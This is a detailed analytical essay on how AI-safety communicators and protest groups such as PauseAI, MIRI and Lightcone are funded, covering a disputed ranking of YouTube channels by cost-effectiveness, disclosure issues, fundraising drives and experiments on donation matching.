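Trazzi had the most complaints. Abramovitch had given his TikTok clips a score of 18, and Trazzi calculated 389. They disagreed partly about cost. Trazzi counted only the four weeks for which he had a grant, at $2,000 a week, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks he had been posting, or $26,000. Abramovitch's rule seems better, since the clips took work whether or not anyone was paying. But Trazzi also thought Abramovitch's estimate of viewing time was too low by a factor of ten. With Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120, still more than six times the published one.

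He also disputed the weights. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's YouTube channel a weight of 0.2 and Miles's 12, 60 times as much, although Trazzi's second most popular video was an interview with Miles. Trazzi estimated 2.7 for his own channel. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable but thought a very low weight for TikTok might be fair, since most people there are idly scrolling.

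Miles found that the study had left out his Computerphile videos, which account for most of the time people have spent watching him. Including them would raise his total from 31.6 million minutes to between 121 million and 144 million. He also objected to the $1 million that Abramovitch had listed as his cost, because he had received about $300,000. With both corrections, he would be 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as the study suggested. But the $1 million was meant to include the value of his time, so the second correction is doubtful. Without it, he would be about four times as cost-effective. Neither estimate includes whatever Computerphile spent on the videos.

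Jeff Kaufman questioned using minutes watched as the unit. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, though the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but preferred the hour-long video if 5 to 6 million people watched it. This implies that he values a minute of the long video only about 60% as much as a minute of the short one, while the formula counts them equally. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, defended long videos, saying that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times as much for their views, which he took as a sign that short clips rarely get people to act.

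Michael Dickens, an EA writer, recalculated the rankings to see how much they depended on the unit. He used views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, and then combined the two. A combined score of 1 is roughly average.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
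| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips move from near the bottom to first place when the unit of measurement changes, so the study doesn't show whether short clips are worth funding. AI in Context and AI Species rank high either way, while Rational Animations and *Doom Debates* rank low. The Future of Life Institute's ranking is unreliable because Abramovitch compared views for its whole channel, including some very popular films about weapons, with a rough cost for the podcast alone. AI in Context's ranking is based on only one big video, and one of the people behind it expected the next to do less well.

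Shapira replied that a ranking of past results will always favour established channels over growing ones, and that Nvidia would have looked poor after its first year. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would claim it. By September 2026 the show had grown to 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing a month, according to Shapira. That is 96 minutes per dollar of its budget, or 58 if his time is counted at $100,000 a year. Both figures are much better than its 2025 position suggested, though some of the viewing may come from the advertising he pays for. Trazzi's SB 1047 film got 2,500 hours of viewing on YouTube, or about one minute per dollar. He had hoped to show it to lawmakers, and a few of them might matter more than thousands of ordinary viewers, but viewing minutes don't measure whether it reached them.

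For donors, the treatment of income is a bigger problem than any of the disputed numbers. Abramovitch put the cost of *The Cognitive Revolution* at $750,000 over two years and subtracted $500,000 in revenue, leaving $250,000. If the podcast had earned another $125,000, its score would have doubled with no more viewers. A channel that covered its own costs would get the best score, even though it would need donations least. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured the average effect per dollar, and that the effect of an additional dollar would be more useful to know. He didn't think the results should cause large changes in funding.

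Attention is also only a step towards what donors want. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about these risks, described a more direct method in the comments. His group surveys people before and after they see an article or video, and he reported that on average 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. The group ran the surveys on its own work, and he admitted that its audience figures might be too high. Still, a channel's donors could use such surveys to learn whether its videos change minds, which viewing time doesn't measure.

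### Programmes for creators in 2026

Mox, a venue linked to Manifund, planned a paid, full-time fellowship in which twenty new creators would make videos for three months. It justified the plan with an estimate that each dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes. The estimate was an average from channels that already had an audience, so twenty beginners would probably do worse at first. By February 2026 the Frame Fellowship was training AI safety creators, and Shapira (2026), in *Why I Started Doom Debates*, gave them advice on building a lasting channel.

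Other programmes recruited people who were already popular. One, plzdontkillus, planned to give several dozen influencers scholarships to spend July 2026 at Lighthaven, learning about AI, making videos and competing for prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431* lists the singer Grimes and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the mentors.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, supported a campaign called Team Human, which on 3 October brought together creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. They published videos and asked their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which CAIS will deliver to legislators. On the same day, CAIS and HiiiWAV, an Oakland arts incubator, held the final of a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes, according to CAIS. The winner was a folk song about what people lose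 when machines make art. A few days later, CAIS co-hosted an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and philanthropists.

These programmes don't yet provide the steady income that viewers' donations can. A fellowship ends after some months, and a campaign pays for one burst of videos, whereas Shapira has to pay a producer every month. Popular creators who join a campaign can live on advertising, so they don't depend on viewers who care about AI risk for regular income. At most, the programmes might reduce the need for donations later by helping new creators build audiences that advertisers will pay for.

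Shapira expected institutions to take over some of the cost. In August he told viewers that new sources of money for work on AI risk would probably open within a few months, and urged them to donate before then. This is a fair argument for gifts that cover the autumn, but a weaker one for money the show would still be holding in 2027, which might only replace a grant.

### Independence and disclosure

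Miles's remark about his supporters suggests that a grant can make a communicator more independent by reducing their reliance on advertisers and recommendation algorithms. But it also makes them dependent on the funder. Open Philanthropy paid Rational Animations to make videos about AI risk and about effective altruism, a movement Open Philanthropy funded more than anyone else. It published the grants and their purpose, but few viewers look them up.

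Viewers' money isn't automatically safer than a foundation's. A donor who supplies more than half of a show's income could have as much influence as a foundation, but without a foundation's staff or published reasons for the gift. There is no sign that the largest donor to *Doom Debates* has tried to influence the show. Shapira has given viewers more information than most creators do by listing his donors' gifts by size. He also told listeners that he was helping to recommend grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which matters because his guests and audience include people who might apply.

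Trazzi had promised impartial analysis in his film about SB 1047, and he interviewed both supporters and opponents of the bill. But about an eighth of the budget came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The gift doesn't mean he changed anything, and he disclosed it in his public accounts, but a viewer could still reasonably want to see it in the credits.

The same people also move between communication and advocacy. The director of *Making God* had been creative director at the campaign group ControlAI and artistic director of Trazzi's film, and Shapira's producer had run ControlAI's social media growth. Manifund hosts the project pages, acts as charity for *Doom Debates*, and published a ranking of channels that included some it had helped to fund. Chen and Abramovitch were open about this interest, and the ranking didn't obviously favour Manifund's projects,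 since it upset Trazzi most.

A campaign like Team Human needs clearer disclosure than any of these cases, because viewers see many apparently independent creators making the same request in the same week. CAIS announced its support publicly but didn't say in the announcement whether it paid any of the creators. American rules on paid endorsements were written mainly for products, so a creator paid to promote a policy may have no clear duty to tell viewers. Creators could still disclose the payment at the start of the video, as many already do for sponsors.

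## Appeals by protest and grassroots groups

Grassroots groups want the public to act on the danger that videos about AI risk explain, by writing to their representatives, marching and bringing in their neighbours. The best known, PauseAI, began in May 2023 as a group of volunteers. It campaigns for a worldwide pause on building the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore founded and runs, makes the same demand in the United States. Both have worked on small budgets and have told donors that they had only weeks or months of money left.

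PauseAI's case for donations rests on the idea that politicians need visible support from voters before they will act on AI risk. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, illustrates this with an imagined member of the European Parliament. She hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about it. If constituents had been writing for six months, she could act on the same briefing and defend herself to her colleagues. The example has some basis in fact. At a conference PauseAI held at the Parliament in February 2026, one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to build that support to complement the briefings from groups like MIRI.

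### What the groups asked for

Elmore left Rethink Priorities in 2023 to campaign for a moratorium on AI. In her first Manifund proposal (Elmore, 2023), she worried that political advocacy might be outside the platform's scope. It was within scope, and Manifund later acted as the charity for PauseAI US. She recalled in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that her early money came from a Lightspeed grant and from donors who didn't need a tax deduction and gave between about $400 and $10,000 each.

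In November 2024, Elmore appealed to the public for donations to PauseAI US in *AMA* ("ask me anything") (Elmore, 2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund had made her several speculation grants, so she was surprised to receive nothing in its main round. PauseAI US was fully funded only until the end of December. Its Manifund page sought money for the first half of 2025 and raised $100,000. PauseAI US said this was more than a third of the year's funding, which implies an annual budget of under $300,000 and enough money to last into May.

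PauseAI US became a tax-exempt charity in its own right that December and moved its fundraising to another platform, Zeffy, to save on fees. Donors who had given through Manifund had to send in their names and email addresses to be included in the group's records, so it may have lost some contacts in the move. A later notice on the PauseAI US profile gives a different reason for avoiding Manifund, which is that the platform had hired Caroline Ellison, a former associate of Sam Bankman-Fried. Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud after FTX collapsed.

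A smaller appeal by PauseAI US sought $10,000 for two years of software that helps supporters call their representatives. The table lists the appeals since 2024, with a dash where information is missing.

| Appeal | Sought | Raised | Where | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US, late 2024 | funding for the first half of 2025 | $100,000 | Manifund | – |
| PauseAI US, calling software | $10,000 | $6,375 | Every.org | two listed |
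| PauseAI, mid-2026 | $300,000, $1 million or $3.5 million a year | – | its own website and email | – |
| PauseAI UK, mid-2026 | about £25,000, by one reader's reckoning | – | Manifund page awaiting approval | – |

PauseAI made its own appeal in about June 2026, when it had four months of funding left. It had spent under $600,000 in three years, across more than 15 countries. With $300,000 a year, it could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With $1 million, it would add five posts, including a policy director and a fundraiser, and give new national groups start-up money. With $3.5 million, it would hire five regional organisers instead of two and pay for advertising for the first time. Fournes was over 80% confident that ten times the resources would build a "large, aligned and effective movement" within two years. Ten times PauseAI's past average spending would be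 at most $2 million a year, which is between the $1 million and $3.5 million requests.

The bare survival budget is at least 50% more than PauseAI's average yearly spending so far. The main reason is probably that more of its work used to be unpaid. Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years before the organisation hired its present executive team. If unpaid work counts as a cost, as it did in Abramovitch's ranking of YouTube channels, PauseAI's achievements so far cost well over $600,000. They are still impressive for the money, but donors shouldn't expect the next $600,000 to go as far.

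It is unclear how much of PauseAI's income comes from individuals. In 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs. A year later it wanted to hold a fundraiser so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing", which suggests that institutions had supplied much of its money. Its French branch depends less on institutions and has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. PauseAI calls it the first branch to sustain itself. The British branch relied on the central organisation, which had promised to fund it only until the end of June 2026, according to a reader's comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*. At PauseAI US, the 2024 appeal covered a little over a third of a year's budget, though gifts on Manifund can also come from regrantors.

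### The claim that grassroots work is underfunded

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026) made the case for these organisations as a group. Vael Gates, who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control, compiled the roundup with an anonymous co-author. Gates thought that grassroots advocacy, along with public communication, was "arguably" the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential, and that the shortage affected both ordinary charities and nonprofits that may lobby freely. Gates added that poor organisations get used to being poor and stop attempting things they could do.

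Most of the organisations wrote their own entries, and no one independently verified the claims. Gates said so at the top and warned that inclusion was not an endorsement. The roundup is therefore a useful directory, but it is not an evaluation like SFF's or Giving What We Can's. Gates's experience in the field is a reason both to take the overall judgment seriously and to expect some sympathy for the groups.

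PauseAI spent less in three years than Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety on an average day in 2025, roughly $1 million. But a small budget doesn't prove that a group is underfunded, because that depends on what more money would achieve. The roundup's claim also relies heavily on the word "potential".

Some political work on AI is well funded. Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and has several political action committees (PACs), had raised over $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That $20 million is more than thirty times what PauseAI had spent since 2023. Large donors are evidently much more willing to pay to influence elections than to pay for marches and letter-writing.

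### Why large funders hold back

Reputation is the reason people in the field mention most. AI safety groups have mostly worked through insiders in governments and AI companies, and a protester who frightens people could damage those relationships. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI, a more radical group, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Stop AI's founders had belonged to PauseAI. Elmore told reporters that she had expelled them because they wanted to commit illegal acts of civil disobedience, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), which appeared after an attack at Sam Altman's home.

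The groups that ask the public for money had already rejected illegal tactics, but funders may still worry that the public won't distinguish between groups. One commenter on PauseAI's split from its American namesake claimed that SFF had blocked funding for all advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes by fictional characters. The commenter said SFF had more or less told PauseAI that this was why it couldn't get a grant.

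That account is second-hand, and SFF's grants are only partly consistent with it. SFF made speculation grants to PauseAI US in 2024, and in 2025 it awarded $1.6 million to MIRI, which spends more on public outreach than on anything else. If SFF has such a rule, it must be recent or narrower than the commenter suggested. The Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI also shows that some institutions will fund a protest group. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas is harder to interpret, but staff at the LTFF thought it ruled out funding for campaigns to pause AI.

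Other funders may doubt that protests work. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* accused the group of copying the climate movement without its scientific consensus, and compared protesting superintelligence to staging an Extinction Rebellion blockade in the mid-nineteenth century. The critic also disliked the group's alliances with people who oppose AI for unrelated reasons.

Da Rui and Fournes answer that protesters can leave the scientific argument to experts and briefers, and instead show politicians that voters care enough to remember the issue at an election. This reply works if the voters care about catastrophic risk. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, who supports the organisation, estimated that about half of those who join there are much more interested in other complaints about AI. PauseAI tries to limit this drift by requiring its branches to agree to shared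 positions and a code of conduct, and it can withdraw their right to use its name.

PauseAI's evidence of results is mixed. Its London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people, and it called this the largest AI safety protest yet. A campaign by twelve national groups produced thousands of emails to representatives. These figures measure activity rather than influence. The best evidence of influence is an open letter organised by PauseAI UK and signed by over 60 British politicians. It criticised Google DeepMind over testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the UK's AI Security Institute did not have access to before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google might have done this anyway, but it did change the practice the letter criticised, and most appeals in this field have no evidence that strong.

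Coefficient Giving's current offer to new organisations, Project Tailwind, suggests that it has priorities other than protest. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, but only for technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. A protest group would have to find its money elsewhere, although this doesn't show that Coefficient thinks protests are useless.

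Funders also have a more concrete, legal reason for caution. An American charity may do some lobbying but can't support candidates. Another kind of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit, but its donors generally get no tax deduction. Elmore set out to create both kinds, and told Forum users that political groups can't get money from many common charitable sources. Caleb Parikh closed the LTFF partly because of similar legal risks.

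The legal limits still allow charities to fund or carry out much of these groups' work, such as holding conferences, training volunteers and organising marches. PauseAI US raised its $100,000 under Manifund's charitable status. The limits matter most for lobbying campaigns and candidates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, told readers in September 2026 that billionaires had covered most of the obvious opportunities in AI safety, but that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, needed small donors because they couldn't take certain institutional money.

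### The split between PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI publicly cut ties with the American group in 2026, in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Both groups demand a pause, but they disagree about how to treat people who work at AI companies. PauseAI wrote of its opponents, "We do not attack their character", and considered such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore often condemns individuals by name, and has argued that polite criticism is too easy to ignore.

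Commenters disagreed about both the decision and the reasons for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate grounds and said that in its position he would probably have renamed his own organisation to get away. Others found it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. One objected to Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers, while another replied that asking for criminal trials is not a call for violence. Liron Shapira, who had hosted her on his show, thought she sometimes judged people without enough argument, but valued her for making it easier for others to speak bluntly.

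PauseAI and PauseAI US have almost the same name but separate bank accounts, so a gift to one does not fund the other. PauseAI US can offer Americans a tax deduction. A brief note in PauseAI's June appeal said that the appeal concerned only the international organisation, but one reader wanted a fuller account of how the two had developed together.

Donors also have to decide how much a group's way of campaigning matters. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) ranked PauseAI US among its top five candidates and the international group, PauseAI, a tier lower. In 2026, Alexander sided with PauseAI over PauseAI US, calling the US group "hostile and annoying" but not monsters. He suggested that Americans could ask PauseAI about its plans for the United States, join PauseAI US and put up with its flaws, or join StopTheRace, a smaller group he liked.

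The split might eventually make PauseAI easier for institutions to fund, if its association with Elmore was part of what deterred them. Until then, a small gift to either group is unlikely to displace a large grant. But the commenter who described SFF's rule thought PauseAI had become too anxious about upsetting big funders and their allies. Someone who gives to a protest group because it is independent may not want it to become more acceptable to foundations.

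### Paid organisers and undisclosed donors

In September 2026, Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* accused the group Irreplaceable of astroturfing, which means presenting a wealthy sponsor's campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Irreplaceable had launched on 28 August and was planning student walkouts at more than 100 colleges that October. It was offering organisers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen campuses each. Its privacy page mentioned two funds but named no donors. One of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said that Irreplaceable originated from CAIS.

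Protos quotes no reply from Irreplaceable or CAIS. There is little wrong with paying organisers, since PauseAI does it too and openly asks donors for the money. Da Rui and Fournes argue that money can buy training and tools but not the relationships through which people persuade each other, and a student who walks out of class has still chosen to do so. Protos also mentions Bankman-Fried's old links to EA, which are irrelevant to who funds Irreplaceable.

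The missing names are the stronger part of the charge. Secrecy is a particular problem for this kind of group because it offers politicians evidence of public concern, and a politician trying to judge how many voters care about AI would want to know whether a walkout came from a hundred independent student groups or from one well-funded office. PauseAI announced its grant from the Future of Life Institute when it arrived, and Irreplaceable could also name its funders.

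### Attention since September 2026

In June, PauseAI told donors that a movement must exist before a crisis because sudden political openings close quickly. An opening came in September, a few weeks before PauseAI's money was due to run out. According to polling quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the importance American voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

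Lawmakers responded, but the meetings Zvi describes were with MIRI. About six members of Congress came to a meeting with Nate Soares that was planned for one, and Representative Greg Casar had become concerned about extinction after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book. This supports PauseAI's view that politicians move when voters start to care. It is weaker support for the idea that politicians need an organised movement first, since news and a book prompted much of the response. MIRI is now collecting names for a march on Washington, which it will hold if 100,000 people sign up.

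PACs have to report their finances, so their donation figures are available. Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to most AI regulation, reported no new donations for the third quarter. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said that PACs favouring AI safety had become "a major funding force". Comparable figures for the protest groups don't appear to be public. In late November, Gates still thought the groups were badly short of money, even if the September surge had brought them some.

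## What the drives raised, from whom and when

The table compares the main drives. Amounts from individuals exclude matching funds, "up to" marks totals that may include money from institutions or regrantors, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Drive | Year | Target | Raised from individuals | Match offered | Donors | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer | 2014 | $200,000 | about $200,000 | 1:1 | 116 | yes |
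| MIRI, summer | 2015 | five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | none | 263 | two of five |
| MIRI, autumn | 2016 | three, from $750,000 to $1.25 million | $589,248 | none | 251 | none of three |
| MIRI, December | 2017 | three, from $625,000 to $1.25 million | about $2.2 million | $300,000 | 358 | all three |
| LTFF | 2023 | $6.2 million with the match | about $1.75 million | 2:1, up to $3.5 million | – | not by 21 December |
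| Lightcone | 2024 | $3 million | up to about $2.1 million | none | – | no |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | half a year's costs | up to $100,000 | – | – | – |
| SB 1047 film | 2024–25 | $55,000 | up to $119,000 | – | – | yes, but the film cost $157,000 |
| MIRI, December | 2025 | $6 million with the match | $1,802,437 | 1:1, up to $1.6 million | about 350 | no |
| Lightcone | 2025 | $2 million, ideally $3 million | about $1.46 million | 12.5%, up to $325,000 | 69 on one page | probably not |
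| *Doom Debates* | 2026 | $50,000 | $50,000 | none | 1 | yes |

Whether a drive met its target depended mostly on how high the organisation had set it. MIRI met its 2014 target by raising about $200,000 from donors, but missed its 2025 target despite raising nine times as much. In 2014 it asked only for the amount its matchers had promised to match, while in 2025 it asked for two years of reserves. The sums raised are therefore a better guide to public support than the last column, which shows whether each drive met its target.

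### How the organisations counted

These totals are the organisations' own counts, not audited figures. Audited accounts would normally show a charity's donations for a whole year rather than for a single drive.

MIRI's 2025 figure is the most carefully checked, because MIRI kept reconciling it with late payments until April 2026.

In January 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure announced that its 2024 drive had raised over $2.1 million and that it expected another $100,000 to $200,000. A year later it described the result as just above $2 million. The drive's progress bar counted donations from any source, so the total may include money from institutions. An earlier copy of the appeal shows the bar at $1,622,401.

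Adding up the totals from several pages can count some gifts twice. Lightcone Infrastructure also had a page on Manifund, which shows $82,005 raised towards $1 million. At least one donor to its 2024 drive gave $5,000 through Manifund, so that total probably overlaps with the one on the drive's progress bar.

The 2025 figure for Lightcone Infrastructure comes from a donation page that stayed open after the drive. By August 2026 the page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, $1,200 more than in June.

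Some of the LTFF's public donations were not individuals' own money. Zhang publicised the match in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's Manifund page, where the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger committed most of his remaining regranting budget. He worried that passing the money to another grantmaker defeated the purpose of regranting, but thought the fund's shortage of money justified it.

### Fast starts and slow starts

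The LTFF and MIRI raised similar sums from the public, but at very different speeds. The LTFF had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million after two weeks, roughly 60% of what it needed to get its full match. MIRI had received only 29% of its 2025 donations by Christmas Eve.

Large donors explain some of the difference. Zhang wrote early in the LTFF's drive that several had promised gifts. A few such promises can make a drive look almost finished before most small donors have heard of it. Without them, a drive can look like a failure until the last week. So an early total is a poor guide to how many people support an organisation or how much it will raise.

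### Why the average gift misleads

MIRI's 350 donors gave an average of about $5,150 in 2025, but about 300 of them gave less than that. The other 50 or so gave roughly $5,000 or more.

The published figures don't show how much less than $5,000 each of the 300 smaller donors gave. If each gave almost $5,000, together they gave nearly $1.5 million, and the 50 larger donors gave about $300,000, or 17% of the total. If the 300 gave almost nothing, the 50 gave nearly all of the money.

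MIRI published more detail about its 2017 drive, which helps narrow this down. The 310 or so people who gave less than $5,000 that year averaged at most about $750. If MIRI's smaller donors also averaged $750 in 2025, they gave about $225,000 in total, and the top 50 donors supplied 88% of the money raised. Even if the smaller donors averaged twice that, the top 50 supplied three quarters.

A few large donors also raised the 2017 average considerably. Donors gave an average of about $6,160, not counting the poker players' match, but about two thirds of them gave less than $500. The average falls to about $4,040 without Vitalik Buterin, and to about $2,450 without the half dozen or so people who gave over $50,000, which is close to the averages of $2,400 in summer 2015 and $2,350 in 2016.

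| Drive or fund | Average gift | What is known about a typical gift | Largest known gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | $6,160 | most gave under $500 | $763,970, or 35% of the unmatched money |
| MIRI, 2025 | $5,150 | most gave under $5,000 | – |
| Lightcone, 2024 | – | – | $150,000, or about 7% |
| Lightcone, 2025 | $21,100 on its donation page | – | – |
| *Doom Debates*, since 2024 | at least $3,200 | most gave $500 or less | $200,000, over half |
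| Longview's public fund, 2025 | $690 | – | – |

Lightcone's average for 2025 is so high that the count of 69 supporters may be incomplete. If the count is right, Lightcone had a fifth as many donors as MIRI and raised four fifths as much money. The average for *Doom Debates* is a minimum because its host published only a rounded total and ranges of gift sizes.

MIRI's 2025 figures contain very little information about the largest gifts. It thanked 18 of the 50 larger donors by name, in alphabetical order and without amounts. Its totals for new and returning donors show only that no new donor gave more than about $685,000 and no returning donor more than about $1.1 million. The figures don't show whether the $582,427 that arrived on the last day came from many people or mostly from one. MIRI also counts all anonymous donors as one person, which makes the average per donor slightly too high.

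If a few people supplied most of the money, the next year's total depends on whether they give again. A fall of a million dollars might mean that MIRI's argument had become less popular, or that two donors had changed their plans. The number of donors is a steadier measure of support. MIRI had about 350 donors in 2017, 2018 and 2025, while donations rose from at most $950,000 in 2018 to $1.8 million in 2025. US prices rose by roughly 30% in that time, so most of the increase came from larger gifts in real terms.

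### Who gives

Donors' comments are the best evidence of who they are, but they cover only a small part of the money. Eighteen of the gifts mentioned in comments on Lightcone's 2024 appeal total about $50,000, less than 3% of what the appeal raised. Drethelin's opening gift was three times that total. People who comment on a forum are also likely to value forums, so they may not be typical of all donors.

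Many of these donors work on AI safety. One, who had moved into the field from academic mathematics, found it hard to put a price on what LessWrong had given them. They took their estimated gain in income from the career change as the minimum value and gave $5,000. A full-time alignment researcher also gave $5,000 and said they couldn't have entered the field without the site. Lightcone encouraged donors to use matching programmes at employers such as Google, so it presumably expected money from people in software more generally.

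Cryptocurrency holders give less often but in larger amounts. They supplied two thirds of MIRI's 2017 total. Lightcone Infrastructure lists Buterin and Jed McCaleb, both past MIRI donors, among the people who have given to it or strongly recommended it. Lightcone claims that many LessWrong readers got rich by acting on ideas they found there, such as buying cryptocurrency and Nvidia shares early. In 2025, one donor gave shares worth about two weeks' pay, which they had bought because of particular posts.

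Habryka is one of Lightcone's larger donors. He donated about $300,000 at the end of 2023, from cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and later gave up his salary. During the 2024 drive, he wrote that staff had earned about half their usual pay for six to eight months. The pay they gave up was in effect a donation, but the total doesn't include it.

Many Lightcone donors wrote that they felt indebted to it. One had moved to Berkeley with a single suitcase during the worst year of their life and rented a basement room at Lighthaven for about a month. They remembered the late conversations by the fire as much as having a place to sleep. An unemployed donor gave $20, and another donor gave $100 because LessWrong was worth about as much to them as a year of Twitter's paid service.

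One donor described nine steps in deciding to give $1,000. They had lost over $10,000 when FTX collapsed and worried about future emergencies. Then they imagined waking up to the news that LessWrong had closed, and how much they would regret not having helped. They reached $800 or $900 and rounded up, partly to get the T-shirt.

Another donor calculated a fair share of the roughly $2 million Lightcone needed. The site seemed to have 4,000 monthly users, and perhaps half of them could pay, so each would owe about $1,000. The donor thought this was far too much for a forum and gave $200 in protest and appreciation. Habryka replied that the usage graph was misleading and that about 10,000 people logged in each month. If half of them could pay, each share would be $400, twice what the donor gave.

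People who give for these reasons may not give to another AI safety group if Lightcone closes, because they don't owe that group anything. Recognition also matters to some of them. Lightcone offered a bench or similar object with a plaque for $1,000, then doubled the price because too many people wanted one.

Hubinger, an LTFF donor, had once been one of the fund's managers. Zhang asked regrantors not to support the fund if they had received its money in the past year or expected to apply soon. The rule is needed because the same people in this field give, receive and judge grants, but it can't prevent conflicts of interest among donors who use their own money.

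Donors outside the United States face extra costs. One British donor gave Lightcone £5,000 through a charity that passes money to American nonprofits. Tax relief added 25%, the charity kept 4%, and $7,260 reached Lightcone. The charity charges at least £250, which would use up all the tax relief on its minimum gift of £1,000. In 2025 an Australian offered to give to charities that qualify for Australian tax relief if an American gave the same amount to MIRI or Lightcone. These arrangements take effort and probably discourage people who want to give $50.

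### Three matches compared

The three largest recent drives with matches offered donors very different terms.

| | LTFF, 2023 | MIRI, 2025 | Lightcone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to each $1 given | $2 | $1 | 12.5 cents |
| Cost to donors of each $1 the charity receives | 33 cents | 50 cents | 89 cents |
| Donations needed to use up the match | $1.75 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Donations received | about $1.75 million | $1.80 million | about $1.46 million |
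| Part of the match used | all, over a month early | all, on the last day | a little over half, at most, on the page's total |

The LTFF's matching rate was sixteen times Lightcone's, but it raised only about a fifth more from donors. If larger matches strongly encouraged giving, one would expect a bigger difference. Lightcone's 2024 drive, which had no match, may have raised more than any of the three.

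But the organisations differed in many other ways. Lightcone was close to shutting down and could say so on its large forum, while MIRI had enough money for fifteen months. The risk of closure may have helped Lightcone raise as much as it did despite the poor match.

The EAIF, the LTFF's sister fund, had the same match and shared an appeal with the LTFF, but by 21 December its donors had given only about $650,000. The terms of the match can't explain the gap between the two funds, so donors evidently cared a great deal about what each fund did.

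### Experiments on matching

Researchers can isolate the effect of a match by offering it to a random part of a charity's mailing list. Karlan and List did this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving* (2007), using letters to over 50,000 past donors to a liberal political nonprofit in the United States. Some letters offered a match of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1, and the rest offered none. The match increased both the share of people who gave and the money raised per letter. The higher rates did no better than 1:1, although a 3:1 match halves the donor's cost for each dollar the charity receives compared with a 1:1 match.

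This suggests that people respond to whether a match exists more than to its ratio. If so, Open Philanthropy's 2:1 offer may have drawn no more donations than a 1:1 offer would have. But the 2:1 offer still gave the LTFF twice as much matching money for each gift, so the fund had good reason to prefer it.

The match's effect also varied widely between groups of donors. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States*, a summary of the same trial, reports that the match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, and had little effect in the others. Nobody has tested such a match on AI safety donors, many of whom live in places like Berkeley, in a state Bush lost.

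Lightcone's match was well below 1:1, and there is less evidence on such matches. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) reports an experiment in which nearly 20,000 past donors received letters, some offering a match of either $1 for each $1 given or $1 for every $3. It found only weak evidence that either match worked. Across the whole sample, giving rose only after the match had expired, when gifts no longer brought in extra money, so price is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

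Active supporters tended to respond well in that trial, but people who had stopped giving either ignored the match or gave less. This matters for MIRI, which was writing in 2025 to people it hadn't approached through a drive for six years. In the trial, a match below 1:1 could also do harm when the letter suggested a high amount, such as $75. Lightcone combined a 12.5% match with rewards that started at $1,000. Lightcone's donors are very different from people answering a charity's letter, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small match is harmless.

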